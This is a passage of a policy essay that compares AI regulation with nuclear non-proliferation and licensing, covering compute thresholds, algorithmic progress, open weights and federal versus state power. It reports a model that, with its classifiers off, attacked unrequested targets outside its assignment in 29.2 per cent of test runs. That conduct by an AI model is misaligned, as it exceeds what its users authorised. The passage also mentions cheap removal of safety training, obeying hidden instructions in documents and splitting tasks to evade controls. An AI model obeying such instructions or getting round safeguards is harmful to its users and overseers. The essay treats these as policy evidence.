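Chinese developers also have ways around the controls other than smuggling. Commerce approved sales to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped by May. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which Commerce tried to prevent with its rule of 16 November. Renting has no real equivalent in nuclear smuggling, because nobody can enrich uranium remotely in another country's plant.

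### How many chips are enough

Suppose a developer has 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the two Senate testing bills. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data.

*chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000*

With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw about 40 megawatts, well below the data centres that are easiest to spot. If training methods improve threefold a year, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the compute. That would take about 3,200 chips drawing less than 5 megawatts, which could fit in an ordinary industrial building. The Hao Global shipments would have supplied more than enough chips. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, the cost would fall from about $140 million to about $15 million.

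The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, MIRI drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the lines are averaged.

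Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 tests and placed models and tests on a single scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

*capability = k × log(compute) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. To estimate *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The estimate of *k* is the weak point in this calculation. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year,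 using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, collects published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The essay also derives a figure of 2.23 from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested individual innovations by training small models with and without them.

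| Yearly improvement | Origin of the figure | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Lowest estimate in Epoch AI's collection | 23,900 |
| 2.23-fold | Derived from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5,800 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 800 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 290 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher figure | 8 |
| 300-fold | Highest estimate in Epoch AI's collection | 1, for about a month |

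The bottom two rows are hard to believe. Some estimates are based on only a handful of models, and the same method of fitting trend lines has produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. As a check, Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model's much higher score on a test of general knowledge implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Even so, a compute control would be nearly as strong after two years only at the rate in the top row.

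Small developers may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and finds that this switch helps much more at large scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the improvement in hardware. The table also leaves out the cost of staff, failed experiments and training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions.

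Some of the progress that requires the least compute also depends on access to a better model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Companies that sell access to frontier models can try to detect customers who are collecting answers for distillation. They can't do this with an open-weight model, because its users run it on their own machines.

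Better hardware has the opposite effect. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were each worth about 2.5 H100s on average, so 1,300 of them could replace the 3,200 H100s in the example. A register of chips would also have to become more accurate as shipments grow and training needs fall. That quarter's TPU shipments equalled 2 million H100s, and the 29,000 in the example are about 1.5 per cent of that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If TPU shipments grew at the same rate for two years while training needs fell to 3,200 H100s, a register that missed one chip in 4,000 from a single quarter would leave enough unrecorded for the training run. The IAEA's task has not become harder in this way, because its significant quantities stay the same.

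Frontier developers remain visible because they use efficiency gains to build more capable models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a developer that used 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need the equivalent of more than 700,000 for the same period two years later. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute controls may influence when a capability spreads rather than whether it does. They also note that specialised models can escape the controls. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, beat every human expert at its task with far less compute than a general model needs.

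### Copies that nobody can recall

A state that has made one bomb needs another significant quantity of fissile material to make the next, while a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. A model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers is a 2-terabyte file, which a fast commercial connection could transfer in less than half an hour. Whoever receives it can run it on one or a few servers. Running thousands of copies at once would still take a lot of hardware, so compute controls can limit the scale at which a thief uses a stolen model, but they can't prevent him from using it.

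A government can also remove nuclear material. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which had inherited it from the Soviet Union and agreed to give it up. No government could do the same with an open-weight model, because nobody knows who has downloaded it. Sastry and colleagues call this a major limit of the comparison with uranium, since someone with moderate expertise can use published weights without the compute needed to train them.

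Modifying a released model is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single processor.

How much this matters depends on how good the released models are. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in its previous measurement. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

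In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar gap, with GLM-5.2 matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. However, a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost half. If so, the four-month gap could be nearly eight months, which is still less than a year.

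### Counting the developers

Nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first bomb was tested. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India followed in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has any. In 1963 President Kennedy thought there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade.

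Control of material only partly explains why he was wrong. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an essay in Foreign Affairs, lists several other reasons. American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, cost helped to end those of Sweden and Switzerland, and Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and some could build a bomb fairly quickly. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe.

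AI developers have multiplied much faster. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the middle of 2025, roughly a dozen developers in the United States, China and France had trained models with that much compute. These figures are estimates made outside the companies, because most don't publish their training compute. The comparison shows only how quickly each technology spread, since a model at that scale is not as dangerous as a bomb.

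Frontier AI development is still concentrated in two countries. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, calculates that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute in Epoch AI's database of frontier models. In a broader count that includes notable models of any size, the United States produced 50 in 2025, China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and Britain one each, according to Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*.

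Perhaps five developers are now at the frontier, all of them American or American-owned companies that have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. An American licensing requirement could cover all of them, because officials know who they are and could find their data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that strict rules might drive such work abroad. Developers who moved would still need chips, which the United States could refuse to export.

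More developers could follow within a year, probably the dozen or so that had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025 and some newer ones. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were only four or five months of progress apart. A licensing law would keep covering American followers only if its threshold fell as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 10²⁵ two years later, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold each year, but the law would then cover more and more companies, many of them harmless. Chinese developers don't need an American licence, and export controls can slow them down only to the extent that they can't get enough computing power through smuggling, approved sales and rented chips.

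Anyone with a few thousand dollars and some programming skill can modify a model once its weights are published. There may be hundreds of thousands of such people, and no licensing office could find and inspect them all. A licence can therefore apply only to the original developer, before it publishes the weights, and an American licence cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing.

Controlling the frontier can at most delay this group. If an American developer keeps a model with new hacking skills closed, software companies have six or seven months, at the present lag, to find and fix the flaws it can exploit before anyone can download an equally capable model.

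## Dual use and use across the whole economy

Almost any tool can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, so knowing that a technology is dual use doesn't help a regulator much. A regulator needs a marker, something an outsider can observe that separates harmless activity from dangerous activity. Nuclear technology has physical markers, though they are weaker than people often suppose. AI has several possible markers, but an inspector couldn't measure any of them as easily as the enrichment of a uranium sample.

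### From reactor fuel to weapons uranium

Reactor fuel is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons uranium is around 90 per cent, but most of the work of enriching uranium for weapons comes before 5 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would reach 5 per cent by removing 860 of the other atoms, and would then have to remove only about 132 more to reach 90 per cent.

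Real enrichment plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so engineers measure a plant's output in units of separative work, which account for this loss. The table is based on waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and on the 6,000 simple centrifuges that would take a year to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time left to one bomb's worth |
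|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 12 months |
| 5 per cent | 78 per cent | 12 weeks |
| 20 per cent | 92 per cent | 4 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent | 8 days |

A country would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges and turn the product into metal, but a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel would spare it most of the enrichment work. The 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the IAEA lost track of in Iran would be enough for about ten bombs.

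Enrichment level is still a useful marker, because a laboratory can easily distinguish 5 per cent from 60 per cent and no commercial power station needs uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The marker is less clear at the top of the scale, since American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium.

### India's test of 1974

Limits on uranium enrichment do not stop a country from making plutonium for a bomb. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had provided its heavy water. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so an enrichment limit would not have restricted its fuel. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements gave nobody the right to inspect the reactor.

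India maintained that it had kept its promise, because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim had some basis, since the AEC had carried out 27 nuclear tests under Project Plowshare, a programme that aimed to use explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, even provided for its members to share the benefits of such explosions. A civilian nuclear explosive therefore differed from a bomb only in its intended use.

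Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules. A developer that sells an AI model on the customer's promise to use it peacefully is in much the same position as Canada in 1956.

### Possible markers for AI

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a powerful general model that could perform dangerous tasks well, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on such models, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that general-purpose models are generally dual use, and that foundation models may not be a significant regulatory category (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). If nearly every general model is dual use, a regulator needs a more specific category.

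One possibility is to test what a model can do. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares two occasions when a developer held a model back. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 because it could write fake news, and much of the industry dismissed the concern. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview with much better evidence. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the model had found thousands of flaws in every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. It turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had produced two.

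The difference between 2 and 181 is large, but nobody can say where between them a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The result also depends on the tester's skill and on the tools the model can use. Biological risks are even harder to score. In its June 2026 system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, though another tester might reasonably have decided otherwise.

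A developer can also distinguish between users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so the user's identity may be the best available clue to their intent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also distinguishes between owners, allowing bombs only to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. But criminals can steal a trusted user's password, and fifty organisations are a small fraction of those with software to protect.

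The remaining candidate is whether a model's safeguards are on or off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one model with several levels of protection. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI's launch announcement describes plans to give some users less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Part of the protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs.

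Two customers may therefore use the same weights but get very different products. A model with safeguards resembles the denatured fuel of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was supposed to be useless for bombs until someone removed the added isotopes. Biden's order counted a model as dual use even if its developer had added safeguards. That rule is right when weights are stolen or openly released, because anyone who has them can run them without the developer's classifiers. It is too strict for a customer who can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

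*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system's parts from people's practical access to them, which depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. A downloadable model that needs expensive servers may be less accessible than a closed one with a free chat window. A regulator could use capability tests to choose which models need attention, then set conditions based on who is using the model and what safeguards are in place.

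### Ninety-four reactors and a million firms

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most industries, keeps improving and leads the industries that adopt it to invent new things. AI has spread unusually fast. ChatGPT gained a million users within days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). By October 2025, OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users.

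Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The country has about six million firms with employees, so roughly 1.3 million of them use AI, compared with 94 power reactors. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Assigning two to every firm that uses AI would take about 2.6 million people, roughly the size of the federal civilian workforce.

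Nuclear power also reaches the whole economy, since reactors supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but a bakery cannot cause a meltdown by how it uses that electricity. If the same bakery subscribes to an AI model, it can give the model new tasks and connect it to other systems, so some of the risk from AI depends on what customers do.

Developers also want as many customers as possible. Gibbons contrasts nuclear weapons, which armed forces guard, with AI, whose developers rely on rapid and widespread distribution for their business. Early access to Mythos 5 was limited to trusted users, which gave them time to repair weaknesses. She regards this as a modest step.

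### Regulating models and regulating uses

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that treating AI like nuclear technology inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Their approach would regulate how people use AI, while a reactor-style licence would regulate the model.

Suppose a bank and a hospital both build products on the same AI model. The bank feeds it old lending records and begins to refuse loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. An inspector who tested the model before release would have found nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the bank's data and its decision to rely on the result. The hospital might use a good model for a diagnosis it was never meant to make. Only someone who examined how the bank and the hospital use the model could catch these mistakes.

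If the model tends to obey instructions hidden in the documents it reads, the bank's regulator might discover this months before the hospital's does, and neither could order the developer to fix it. Rules for uses also don't cover people who never tell a regulator what they are doing. A ransomware gang, for example, belongs to no licensed sector, and the developer may be the only company able to stop it.

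A country can have both strict and lighter rules, as long as the lighter ones do not require a federal inspector in every office. Nuclear regulation already includes something similar, which critics of the analogy tend to overlook.

### Licences for radioactive materials

On 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, Oak Ridge shipped a small amount of radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Radioisotopes are now common tools in medicine and industry. American hospitals use technetium-99m in tens of thousands of scans a day. Pipeline companies check welds with iridium, road builders measure the density of asphalt with caesium, and manufacturers sterilise syringes with cobalt.

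American regulators supervise about 18,000 licences for such materials and demand more of the holder as the danger of the material increases. The last column here shows what a similar scale for AI might look like.

| Level | Nuclear example | What the rules require | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Smoke detector | A licence for the company that distributes it, none for the household | Writing assistant |
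| General licence | Some factory gauges | Automatic permission with standard conditions, sometimes registration | Customer-service system |
| Specific licence | Hospital isotopes | An application, trained staff and inspections | Medical diagnosis |
| Extra security | Large cobalt source | Background checks, guarded storage and national tracking | Model without its cyber or biology safeguards |
| Reactor licence | Power station | Full review by the NRC | Training a frontier model |

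Sellers do much of the enforcement, because they must check that a buyer has the right licence before shipping. AI companies could likewise check the licences of customers who want fewer safeguards. A large hospital or university can get a broad licence that lets its own radiation safety committee approve individual users. An AI regulator could give a well-run research institute similar freedom, so that it would not need a new permit for each experiment.

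The system has weaknesses. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its staff had invented a company and obtained an NRC licence for it within 28 days. They then altered the licence and used copies to arrange purchases far above the original limit. In a second test, which the GAO reported in 2016, one of three invented companies got a licence and found two sellers. Each agreed to supply an amount that needed only ordinary checks, but the combined amount required stricter security. AI users could similarly evade controls by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests to different companies.

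In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. An accident with one source stays fairly local, but if one hospital's AI system has a dangerous flaw, every other customer of the same model may have it too. The tiers also depend on radioactivity, which instruments can measure, while an AI regulator would have to sort uses by judgement. People can also download open-weight models without a seller checking who they are.

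Despite these limits, the isotope system is a better model than reactor licensing for regulating companies that use AI. It has handled thousands of licence holders without putting each one through anything like a reactor review. Licensing these companies would not replace supervision of AI developers, just as a hospital's isotope licence does not make the reactor that produced the isotopes safe.

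### Federal and state power

State governments issue nearly nine tenths of these licences. States had long regulated X-ray machines and public health, and in 1959 Congress allowed the AEC to transfer its authority over isotopes, uranium ore and small amounts of fissile material to individual states. A governor had to certify that the state had an adequate programme, and the AEC had to agree that the programme was compatible with federal rules. Kentucky became the first of these Agreement States in 1962, and there are now about 40. The NRC reviews each programme every few years and can take the authority back. Some state rules, such as basic dose limits, must match the federal ones, but many others may be stricter.

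Local knowledge can help. In 2007 the GAO's investigators also applied to Maryland, an Agreement State. Officials there wanted to visit the company's premises and said the review would take at least seven months, so the investigators withdrew.

Congress kept reactors under federal control. Minnesota tried to set much stricter limits than the AEC's on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the state had no power to do so, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972. The AEC itself proposed much tighter limits in 1971, which suggests that Minnesota was at least partly right.

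States kept more power than this implies. California passed a law blocking new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state's reason was economic. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, the Court ruled that federal safety law did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law over the plutonium contamination of a worker. The federal government alone decided whether a plant was safe enough to run, but a state could refuse new reactors on economic grounds, and its courts could punish a careless owner.

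The dispute over AI concerns the same division. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate draft of 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on catastrophic risks.

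A good argument for federal rules on the models themselves is that a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state, whereas a hospital's isotopes stay in one state. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for everyone. But in the nuclear case, states gave way to an agency that had to license every plant. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI before creating a comparable agency, it would remove the only binding rules that some developers face.

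The nuclear precedent would support federal control over the release of frontier models, state control over many uses, and the right to sue in state courts. Congress could also let a qualified state enforce federal safety rules, as Agreement States do for isotopes. But most frontier developers are based in California, so an agreement with that one state would cover most of the industry. Congress might therefore prefer to keep a federal inspector involved.

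### The *Foreign Affairs* essay and a reply

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay on problems with the nuclear analogy, by two experts whom Gibbons quotes. In the Russian text that Minval published, the essay repeats two familiar objections, that AI is harder to track than nuclear material and that private companies develop it. It also argues that AI is entering almost every branch of the economy, while nuclear technology has relatively limited uses.

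The essay also questions whether the nuclear record is worth imitating. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. If luck helped prevent a nuclear war, a government that copies the institutions can't count on the same result.

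This is a strong argument against treating the absence of nuclear war as proof that the international system works. It is a weaker argument against domestic regulation, because the NRC's record is based on thousands of inspections and years of reactor operation. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also consider governing AI at home more urgent than building international frameworks.

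A good answer to the essay's point about breadth is that a regulator could cover only the few most capable models and leave the rest of the economy to other agencies or to ordinary law. Perhaps five developers are at the frontier, far fewer than the number of companies that own reactors. Reactor safety rules likewise don't cover every use of electricity. The isotope system also shows that nuclear technology has more uses than the essay allows, and that regulators can treat a hospital and a power station differently.

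The reply works only for dangers that come from the most capable models. It would leave out a small biology model and the bank with the discriminatory lending system. It also doesn't address copying, which Digi24 stresses in its account of the essay. And a regulator that began with five developers would have to keep extending its oversight to cheaper models as they became dangerous, using capability tests that have no agreed pass mark.
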